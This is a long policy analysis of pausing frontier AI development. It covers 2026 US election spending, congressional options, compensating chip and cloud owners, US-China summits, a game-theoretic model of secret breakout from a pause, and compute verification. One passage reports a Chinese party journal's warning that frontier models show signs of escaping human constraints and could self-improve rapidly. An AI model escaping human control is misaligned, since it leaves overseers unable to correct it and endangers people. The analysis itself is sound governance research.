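AI companies and their investors spent heavily before the elections of 3 November. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favoured candidates who wanted light national rules. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics, according to the *New York Times*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards.

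These figures leave out later donations, but the sides were unequal at the start. The first two groups had $190 million available, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. That was less than 0.2 percent of the $107 billion in capital that a strict compute rule would strand, according to the central estimate. An industry facing losses of that size could afford to spend far more in 2028.

The spending seems to have had little effect. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. Those results may partly reflect which candidates each side happened to back in a good year for Democrats. Transformer also concluded that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

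Candidates who talked about AI mostly talked about its immediate harms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among their themes. William Lawrence, who campaigned on fears about data centres and won a Democratic primary for a House seat in Michigan in August, went further. In September he called for a pause on both the construction of data centres and the development of AI models. More candidates like him could turn opposition to data centres into support for limits on training, but a member elected because of concern about electricity bills has no particular mandate to ban a training run.

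### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills from a vote there. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The Sanders–Casar bill would need many Republican votes, and its sponsors have not yet united even the groups most worried about superintelligence.

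Trump would probably veto a compute cap or a pause, but he might sign something weaker. In September, senators of both parties were already discussing a power to block unsafe models, which would put into law something his Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Mandatory tests and outside audits have wide public support, and six large companies have already promised to hire auditors. A training licence limited to a few developers would be harder to enact, because Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licences for new models.

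Congress can also attach a rule to a bill that the president needs. The annual defence bill is the usual choice, and Republicans tried to use it in 2025 to override state AI laws. A president can still veto such a bill, but doing so is politically riskier. In his first term, Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. However, those majorities wanted to fund the armed forces, and many of the same members might remove a disputed AI clause before the bill reached the president.

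Cutting off federal money would work less well against AI than it did against virus research. University laboratories depend on government grants, whereas the leading AI companies train their models with private money, and their Pentagon contracts are tiny by comparison. It would be more effective for Congress to refuse to fund the Justice Department's challenges to state AI laws. This would protect existing disclosure rules.

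Congress can take some useful steps without the president's signature. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and WilmerHale expects both. They could demand the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models, or OpenAI's records of the July incident. These documents could help sponsors turn a broad ban into a bill with definitions that courts could apply. Democrats can also refuse to pass a federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

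Supporters of a pause might therefore use the next two years to prepare a bill for the new president who will take office in January 2029. By then, the July incident will be two and a half years old. Kefauver's bill passed because the alarm came when the bill was already written and Kennedy was willing to sign it. A pause will probably need another frightening event, at a time when its supporters have a bill ready and a president willing to sign it.

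### When alarm speeds up a race

A crisis can also persuade a government to develop technology faster. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans saw it as a sign that they were falling behind, and within a year Congress had created NASA and approved new money for science education. If the next AI shock were a Chinese breakthrough, or a cyberattack by a foreign government's model, many politicians would want more American computing power. They could also easily support export controls, since 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported restricting AI exports to adversaries.

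Strict control of a technology does not necessarily slow its development. After the atomic bombings of 1945, Congress put a civilian commission in charge of nuclear research and made it the only legal owner of the material for bombs. Few American laws have restricted private companies so tightly. But the American stockpile grew from about nine warheads in 1946 to roughly 300 in 1950, because the government wanted more. A president alarmed by AI could likewise require a licence for every large cluster and then direct those clusters to military work, leading to the race that supporters of compute rules had hoped licensing would prevent.

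Warnings about the danger of AI can be used to argue for stopping its development or for racing to build it first. In his August letter, Sanders quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Sanders took this as a reason to stop building them, but governments have usually wanted to own powerful weapons before their rivals did. In September Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and an intelligence chief leads his new task force.

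The public seems to care less about the AI race with China than Trump does. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while eight in ten thought the same about human control. But in a poll published by Fox News (2026), only 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries. The other 49% wanted it to act alone, as did about six in ten Republicans. A Republican president could therefore respond to a crisis with a faster national programme without losing much support in his own party.

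The political response to a crisis would probably depend as much on whom people blamed as on how frightened they were. The July incident encouraged calls for regulation partly because it began in an American company's own test and a government could not have prevented it by building models faster. An attack from abroad would give the Pentagon a much better argument for taking charge.

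## What could compensate the losers

A government that cannot outvote the opponents of a compute rule could try to pay them. Such payments have helped governments close coal plants and phase out dangerous chemicals, but those industries were much smaller than AI.

### How large a payment would have to be

A company should accept a rule if it expects to do better by taking the payment than by fighting the rule. The payment need not cover its whole loss from the rule, because the company might fight and fail. But a company that could probably block the rule will want nearly full compensation.

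Suppose a rule would cost a company *L*, and the company has a probability *b* of blocking it. The government offers to pay *C*, and the company thinks there is a probability *q* that the money will arrive. If the company accepts, it expects to receive *qC* and lose *L*. If it fights, it expects to lose (1 − *b*)*L*. It does better to accept when

*q* × *C* > *b* × *L*.

In the table, *L* is $107 billion, the central estimate of the capital that a strict rule would strand. The table counts all the owners as one company and leaves out the cost of lobbying.

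| Chance of blocking the rule | Offer needed if the company trusts the government | Offer needed if the company sees a 50% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $96 billion | $193 billion |
| 50% | $54 billion | $107 billion |
| 10% | $11 billion | $21 billion |

Congress has never passed a compute rule, so the top row is probably closest to the present situation. A frightening accident would make a rule harder to block and so reduce the compensation needed. In practice there are many owners, and if the government needed all of them to agree, the most stubborn could hold out for more compensation.

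### What a government could offer

| Instrument | Whom it would satisfy | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting existing clusters | Cloud companies, their landlords and lenders | Chipmakers, builders, companies with unfinished sites |
| Free tradable permits | Companies that already use a lot of compute | Newcomers, chipmakers |
| Buying surplus chips | Chip owners, and chipmakers if the government also buys new chips | Taxpayers |
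| Guaranteed contracts | Cloud companies, lenders, some developers | Chipmakers, unless the work needs new chips |
| Limits on liability | Developers | Possible victims, consumer groups |
| A national rule replacing state laws | Developers, business groups | States, many Democrats |

Exempting existing clusters costs the government nothing, but it suits a freeze on new capacity better than a cap on training, because existing clusters can already complete very large training runs.

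With tradable permits, the government caps total compute and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes capping the compute used to run models, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies. It notes that leading carbon markets, including those of the European Union and China, give out permits for free so that companies do not move to places with laxer rules, which AI companies could also threaten to do.

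How permits are distributed determines who gains. Under "grandfathering", a company receives permits for a fraction of its past use, such as 90 units if it used 100. This favours the largest cloud companies. Under "benchmarking", the number of permits depends on a company's current output and an efficiency standard. An efficient newcomer would do better under this method, but the total number of permits could rise with output, which makes it a poor basis for a strict cap.

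A government could also sell the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues called "Plan A", in which countries cap their production of compute and robots, auction the permits and share the revenue among the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". An auction would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because companies would have to pay before building. It would compensate voters instead of the industry, so it would do little to win companies over. But the dividend might help the cap survive, since a president who abolished the cap would also end a payment to every household.

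Buying chips would help most with small owners. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let owners either sell their chips to the government or keep them in a monitored site, perhaps with subsidised electricity. MIRI expects such offers to be most useful for clusters of roughly 16 to 100 H100s, which inspectors would struggle to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so a government could afford to be generous. Whole data centres would need a different approach. *After the AI Crash* (2026), which considers how Congress should respond if the AI boom collapses, suggests turning stranded data centres into a public cloud and funding AI research that companies might abandon. The same could be done with sites that a compute rule left idle.

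Alternatively, the government could leave the data centres in private hands and guarantee to rent them for safety research or to run existing models for public services. The rent would also protect lenders.

Regular payments might also make companies more willing to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. A disaster that harms both firms becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. For a given level of risk, the firms race if their current earnings are low enough and pace themselves if they are high enough, because a firm with a good income has more to lose. An annual contract would add to the income at risk, whereas a lump sum would already have been paid.

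Limits on liability cost the government little at first. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball to protect companies from lawsuits over misuse of their products if they voluntarily meet safety standards set by private certifiers under government oversight. In 1957, Congress similarly limited liability for a nuclear power accident to $560 million through the Price-Anderson Act. But victims could bear part of the cost, and companies would have less reason to be careful. Limiting liability would also undermine Mark Zuckerberg's argument that AI companies need no coordinated slowdown, because that argument relies on their fear of liability.

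Developers have long wanted a national rule to replace state laws, but complying with those laws costs the largest companies so little that they would probably not accept a compute cap in exchange for such a rule. A national rule would be worth more to them if states began to pass much stricter laws.

### Profits from scarcity

Some companies that already own computing capacity might need no compensation, because a freeze would raise its value. Suppose capacity is frozen at 100 units when demand would have reached 150, and the annual rental price per unit rises from 1.00 to 1.40. The owners' annual income rises from 100 to 140. Chipmakers lose the sale of 50 units. Customers pay 40 more for the 100 units that exist and go without the other 50.

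The owners also give up the rent from the 50 units they would have added, but they save the cost of buying and running them. In a competitive market the two would be about equal, so the gain of 40 is a reasonable estimate. If the owners had expected large profits from expansion, they would gain less.

Chipmakers would have no such gain to offset their losses. If the chips for each unit cost 2.00, they would lose 100 in sales, or 56 in profit at Nvidia's latest margin. The owners would gain that much in about 17 months. If the freeze lasted long enough, the owners could compensate the chipmakers and still profit, but they would have no reason to do so voluntarily. If demand kept growing, chipmakers would lose further sales every year, while the owners' rents would probably keep rising.

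A freeze could therefore divide Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, from Nvidia and its suppliers. It would also spare the cloud companies the antitrust risk of agreeing privately to limit capacity. But the division might not be clear-cut, because Amazon and Google design some of their own chips, Meta uses most of its capacity itself, and any company with half-finished sites would want them exempted. A developer that rents computing power would pay more when it renewed its contract, but a long fixed-price contract would let it keep, until then, the gain that would otherwise go to its provider.

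Nvidia's losses would also depend on what the freeze limits. A limit on electrical power would let owners replace old chips with more efficient ones, so Nvidia would keep part of its market, but total computing capacity would continue to grow. A limit on FLOP per second would prevent that growth and cost Nvidia much more.

The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that an agreement between the United States and China to limit new data centres would benefit "every AI player". Each company could cut its capital spending without falling behind, and revenue would have time to catch up with what models can already do. This is plausible for companies that buy chips, but Nvidia would lose sales as they cut spending. The post also accepts that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction, which could wipe out the gains for many shareholders in cloud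 companies.

### Ozone

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a precedent, though the speaker warns that precedents do not make such a treaty normal. The protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer.

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long opposed controls. In September 1986 it began supporting international limits, and in March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it promised to stop making the chemicals. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it hoped to sell substitutes. These cost more, so customers had little reason to buy them until the law restricted CFCs. Nvidia would be much harder to win over, because data centres provide 93% of its revenue and a cap would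 not create demand for a more expensive replacement.

The CFC limits created scarcity profits too. American regulators gave existing producers free allowances based on their 1986 output, and expected prices to rise well above the cost of production. Congress took back part of the gain with a tax that started at $1.37 a pound in 1990. Legislators could also tax away part of cloud companies' gains from a freeze, but the companies would then have less reason to support it.

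Poorer countries received money to comply with the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. The fund pays the additional cost of switching to safer chemicals, usually one project at a time. In 2023 members agreed to contribute just under $1 billion over three years, a record at the time, according to the research institute IISD. A technical panel has estimated that the fund will need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Members were due to discuss this in November, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). An AI agreement would probably also have to offer other countries some benefit, though they might want something else more than money.

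### Tobacco

From the 1930s the American government kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much farmers could sell. The right to sell, called a quota, became valuable property, and many owners rented theirs to other growers. When Congress abolished the system in 2004, it paid owners $7 and growers $3 for each pound of quota. The payments ran for ten years and cost about $10 billion, which the government raised through a levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers. Recipients could sell their future payments to a bank for a lump sum.

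Seventy years after the programme began, the government had to pay people to give up rights that it had originally handed out for free. The buyout removed a limit on production, whereas a compute rule would create one, but owners of free compute permits could likewise demand payment whenever a regulator wanted to tighten the cap. A law could reduce this problem by stating from the start that permits expire and shrink each year.

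The Senate had combined the buyout with a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. In negotiations with the House, legislators kept the payments and dropped the regulation, which Congress did not pass until 2009. Supporters of a compute cap would need to make sure that AI companies could not get compensation without the cap.

### Coal

A German law of August 2020 requires the country to stop generating power from coal by 2038. The government promised €4.35 billion to two companies that burn lignite, a cheap and dirty kind of coal, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. It also offered coal regions up to €40 billion for new industries and infrastructure, about nine times as much as it promised the companies. If AI followed the same pattern, compensating towns and construction workers might cost more than compensating data-centre owners.

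Owners of hard-coal plants had to bid for compensation, and the government accepted the lowest bids. The first auction retired about 4,800 megawatts for €317 million. Owners who waited risked getting less or nothing, because the maximum bid fell in later rounds and the law let the government eventually close the remaining plants without payment. A similar auction could work well for AI chips, because owners know much better than officials how much their chips would earn from running models.

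Negotiated payments are easier to inflate. The European Commission suspected that the lignite companies might receive more than they would lose, since rising carbon prices could have closed some plants anyway. It approved RWE's payment only in December 2023. Chips lose value much faster than power stations, so a government that took three years to settle a price could end up paying for nearly worthless equipment.

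### Would the Constitution require compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that this applies to movable goods as well as land. The government would therefore have to pay for any chips it seized.

A cap on training would probably not count as a taking, because owners would keep their chips and could still run models on them. Courts usually judge such restrictions by a test from 1978, under which owners rarely win. They consider how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

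An 1887 Supreme Court ruling on a Kansas brewery is a fairly close parallel. When Kansas banned alcohol, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to about $2,500, a loss of 75%, compared with 40% in the central estimate for AI chips. The Court ruled that the state owed Mugler nothing. In 1992 it remarked that owners of property other than land should expect that new regulation might even make that property worthless.

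MIRI's treaty would be more open to legal challenge than a simple cap, because it would require clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s to move to secure facilities. If a court treated that requirement as a taking, compensation would normally be the market value of the chips and would not cover the profits a developer had hoped to make from its next model. Nvidia would have no obvious claim for chips it had not yet sold.

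Compensation for a cap would mostly be a political choice. Companies could still sue, and years of uncertainty about the result would give them some bargaining power.

### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The United States has already made a deal over computing power in which the company pays the government. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip, a weaker design made for China, in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Nvidia's finance chief said the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025).

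The latest version covers the more powerful H200 and gives the government a 25% share. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that President Trump first asked for 50%. Huang offered 15% and then accepted 25%, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang also said Nvidia would pay the same share on its newer Blackwell chips if the government allowed their sale and asked for it.

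The arrangement is legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's top lawyer warned the company that paying the government directly had no legal basis (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle* (Sri, 2026) explains that the administration instead sends the chips through the United States for a security review on their way to China, so that it can charge an import tariff.

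Trump imposed the 25% tariff in January under a law that allows tariffs for national security. Chips that support the American technology industry are exempt, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the tariff as applying to chips intended for customers outside the United States.

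The sums could become large. The Commerce Department has approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $17.4 billion, and the government's 25% share would be about $4.4 billion. Huang puts the Chinese market that Nvidia has left behind at about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion. So far there has been little to share. In July a Commerce official told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chip sales there (secwatch.observer).

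Even so, the arrangement gives the government a reason to want more chip sales. A limit on chip production would reduce its revenue, and the president who negotiated the share would have to give up that money. Trump has also said he has considered taking a government stake in Nvidia. If the Treasury had owned shares in November, they would have lost 23% of their value in a week, and a president might hesitate to sign a rule that could cause a similar loss. A government that wanted a freeze could instead take a stake that would gain value when computing power became scarce, such as a share of the rent from existing data centres.

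### Why companies might refuse

A government can promise compensation but cannot force its successors to pay. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that powerful groups are most likely to block a change when it would weaken them politically, because they could then no longer protect any compensation they had been promised. AI companies have reason to fear this, since after five years of a pause they might have less money for lobbying and fewer allies in Congress, just when legislators were looking to cut spending.

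Binding contracts would help companies trust that the government will pay promised compensation. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking agreements with savings banks after Congress changed the rules the banks had relied on. Tobacco farmers who sold their future payments to a bank no longer had to worry that later politicians would stop the payments. Companies also cannot credibly promise to keep supporting the rule. If they received all the money at the start, they could spend some of it on lobbying for repeal, so the government would prefer to pay in instalments.

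Compensation can also encourage the building that the rule is meant to restrain. Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion cluster that will be worth $13 billion without a compute rule and $6 billion with one. If the chance of a rule is 50%, the cluster's expected value is $9.5 billion, less than it costs, so the company would not build it. If the government promises $3 billion to anyone whose cluster loses value because of the rule, the expected value rises to $11 billion and the company would build. Limiting payments to chips ordered before the first public proposal would remove this incentive, provided companies believed Congress would not later move the date.

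The largest obstacle to compensation is the profit that investors expect. Nvidia earns the entire cost of the tobacco buyout in about two weeks. It says its board has authorised another $227.3 billion in share buybacks, more than twice the central estimate of stranded capital for the whole industry. Shareholders lost more than $4 trillion in the November sell-off, while the federal government collects only a little over $5 trillion a year. Taxpayers would be unlikely to agree to fund anything close to full compensation for losses on that scale.

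Compensation would be much cheaper after a crash. Investors would already have given up many of the profits they now expect, and the government could buy unfinished data centres for a fraction of their cost.

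## Whether the United States and China could accept a verified pause

Even a well-compensated American industry would object to a pause that Chinese developers could ignore. A lasting halt therefore requires both governments to agree and each to have some way to check on the other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and took some small steps on AI safety, but neither government has publicly proposed stopping development.

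### What each government would gain or lose

American leaders tend to treat AI as a race that the United States is winning. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He opposed "robust regulation" on 19 November while speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen about global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that staying ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

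The United States has a very large lead over China in AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or less than 6%. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers may be able to use more computing power than these figures show, because they also rent chips in other countries and Epoch AI could not identify the owners of many chips. The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller, probably months.

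If a treaty froze both countries' chips at their present numbers, and China had 7% as much computing power as the United States, the United States would keep a lead of about 14 to one. China would be accepting a permanent gap that American export controls helped to create. But a pause would also stop the United States from using its chips to pull further ahead, which matters more if AI is about to automate AI research. China's choice depends partly on how soon it expects its chipmakers to catch up. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China's leaders privately agree with him, a pause should look better to them than if they expected parity in two years.

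Chinese official writing has become more alarmed about AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese scientists had already gone further. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in calling for global limits on AI that governments could verify.

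Beijing also objects to arrangements that Washington controls. On 16 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it (Zeng 2026, *Foreign Ministry: The Two Sides Are in Communication on the Leaders' Meeting*). Beijing would make the same complaint about a pause that left the United States and its allies in charge of the chip supply. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about survival makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss a halt, but the essay does not offer to let in foreign inspectors.

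### What the summits produced

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, US and Chinese trade negotiators held their first dialogue on AI, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI*. Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At the summit, the two countries set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, and none of these steps limited training or chips.

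The two governments described the dialogue differently in texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". A treaty limiting AI training would have to include agreement on much harder definitions.

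On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

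Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said the two countries had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little by making the new promise, since neither military was likely to admit wanting machines to start a war, and neither can easily check whether the other keeps it. Ng (2026) reported from the summit in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained open.

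It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. The leaders' own discussion may have served as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The warning channel could be useful if the two countries ever agreed to a pause, because a government that found a suspicious data centre would want a quick explanation before deciding whether to restart its own programme.

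### Gan's model of a secret breakout

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models how quickly each country would need to react. Gan uses the model to test pauses like the one in Larsen and colleagues' "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

If one country leads the other by six months, the follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If only the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. If the leader discovers within those 12 months that the follower has continued, it can restart while it is still ahead.

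The two governments then play a game with four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays its monitoring costs in advance.
3. Each country either keeps to the pause or secretly resumes development.
4. If the monitors discover a breakout in time, the other country can restart, and the two race. If they do not, the country that cheated gains a decisive advantage.

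In Gan's example, each country values a race at 1.0 and a pause that both respect at 2.5, before monitoring costs. Cheating without being caught is worth 3.2. A country that keeps pausing while its rival advances gets only 0.6, so it does better to restart too once it learns that its rival has broken the pause.

Monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month. If a country has *w* months in which to respond, the chance that it misses a breakout is e^(−*mw*). Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) on average, against 2.5 for keeping the pause. Keeping the pause is at least as good when

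*m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The shorter the response time, the more monitoring the pause needs. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and a country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. It will therefore accept an *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

At the start, the response time is 12 months, so an agreement is possible. However, Gan assumes that the world's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more chips and closes the same gap faster.

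| Months into the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries value a race at 1.0, so they would rather race than accept the monitoring needed at month 24. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would willingly stay in the agreement. Plan A's pause would have to last more than three times as long.

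Gan finds two ways to extend the pause. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and the monitors check this too, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to keep, and in the example it lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the first day. The limit falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

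### What the dates depend on

The time available for a response shrinks during a pause as long as compute grows and the other inputs stay the same, which are fairly weak assumptions. A treaty that also froze the number of chips, as MIRI's would allow, could prevent this. But that version would cost chipmakers the most and make China's disadvantage permanent.

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including the cost of monitoring. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Gan also assumes that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival overtakes it. In one run, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that pauses for the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, soon after restarting. When the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only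 if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it for a cyberattack.

The follower in Gan's model does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and the Epoch AI figures suggest that China's share is larger. In a variant that corresponds to about 7%, the catch-up time starts at 9.1 months and the agreement ends at month 8. A stronger China would therefore make a pause harder to sustain, unless monitoring became cheaper.

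The example also gives the two countries equal shares of strategic control, both during a pause and in a race. If the leader gets 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. These cases are the closest the model comes to representing China's likely objection that a freeze would lock in American dominance. Giving the follower 55% instead extends the agreement to month 25.7. The United States could therefore have good reason to offer China more influence over how the world uses AI, as long as the offer did not include many more chips.

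Greater fear of catastrophe could delay an agreement. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the model puts it at 80%. A leader who believed the higher figure and discovered a breakout by the rival would keep waiting, because joining such a dangerous race would be even worse. The rival would know this, so nothing would deter it from cheating until safety research had made a race less deadly. At 80%, an agreement would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If both countries thought AI much safer, they would gain too little from a pause to justify the monitoring. In Gan's low-risk case, the agreement lasts about three days.

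Finally, little monitoring is needed to deter cheating in the model. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make a breakout not worth attempting, but a country that attempted one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A defence ministry would probably insist on a higher chance of discovery. Catching 90% of breakouts within 12 months would need an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country in the example would accept.

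### Checks that companies and armed forces would resist

Gan considers the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the secrets it reveals. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that exposing such secrets is often the real obstacle to an agreement, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where to attack. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad.

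In their July 2026 review of eight AI proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that declared data centres obey the rules, that every new chip goes to a declared site, and that no hidden sites exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain technically possible. If cameras and power readings leave doubts about a declared site, inspectors can cut its electricity, and governments can halt any factory whose output they cannot track, as under MIRI's treaty.

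Finding hidden sites is harder. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government tries to hide its chips. At 35% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days but would need more than four years to match Grok 4's training run. A cluster of 100,000 could match that run in five and a half months, which is less than the response time that Gan's example requires.

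The table lists some of the more intrusive checks, how many of the eight proposals include each one, and the objections each check would be likely to meet. The review does not cover these objections.

| Check | Proposals that include it | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside data centres | 7 | Companies would fear theft of their models, and armed forces would fear spying |
| A register of where chips are | 7 | It would also serve as a list of targets in a war |
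| Inspections at short notice of suspected sites | 6 | Armed forces would have to open secret facilities |
| Surveillance from aircraft | 5 | Governments would have to admit foreign aircraft |
| Remote switches that disable chips | 4 | Owners would fear sabotage by whoever held the switch |
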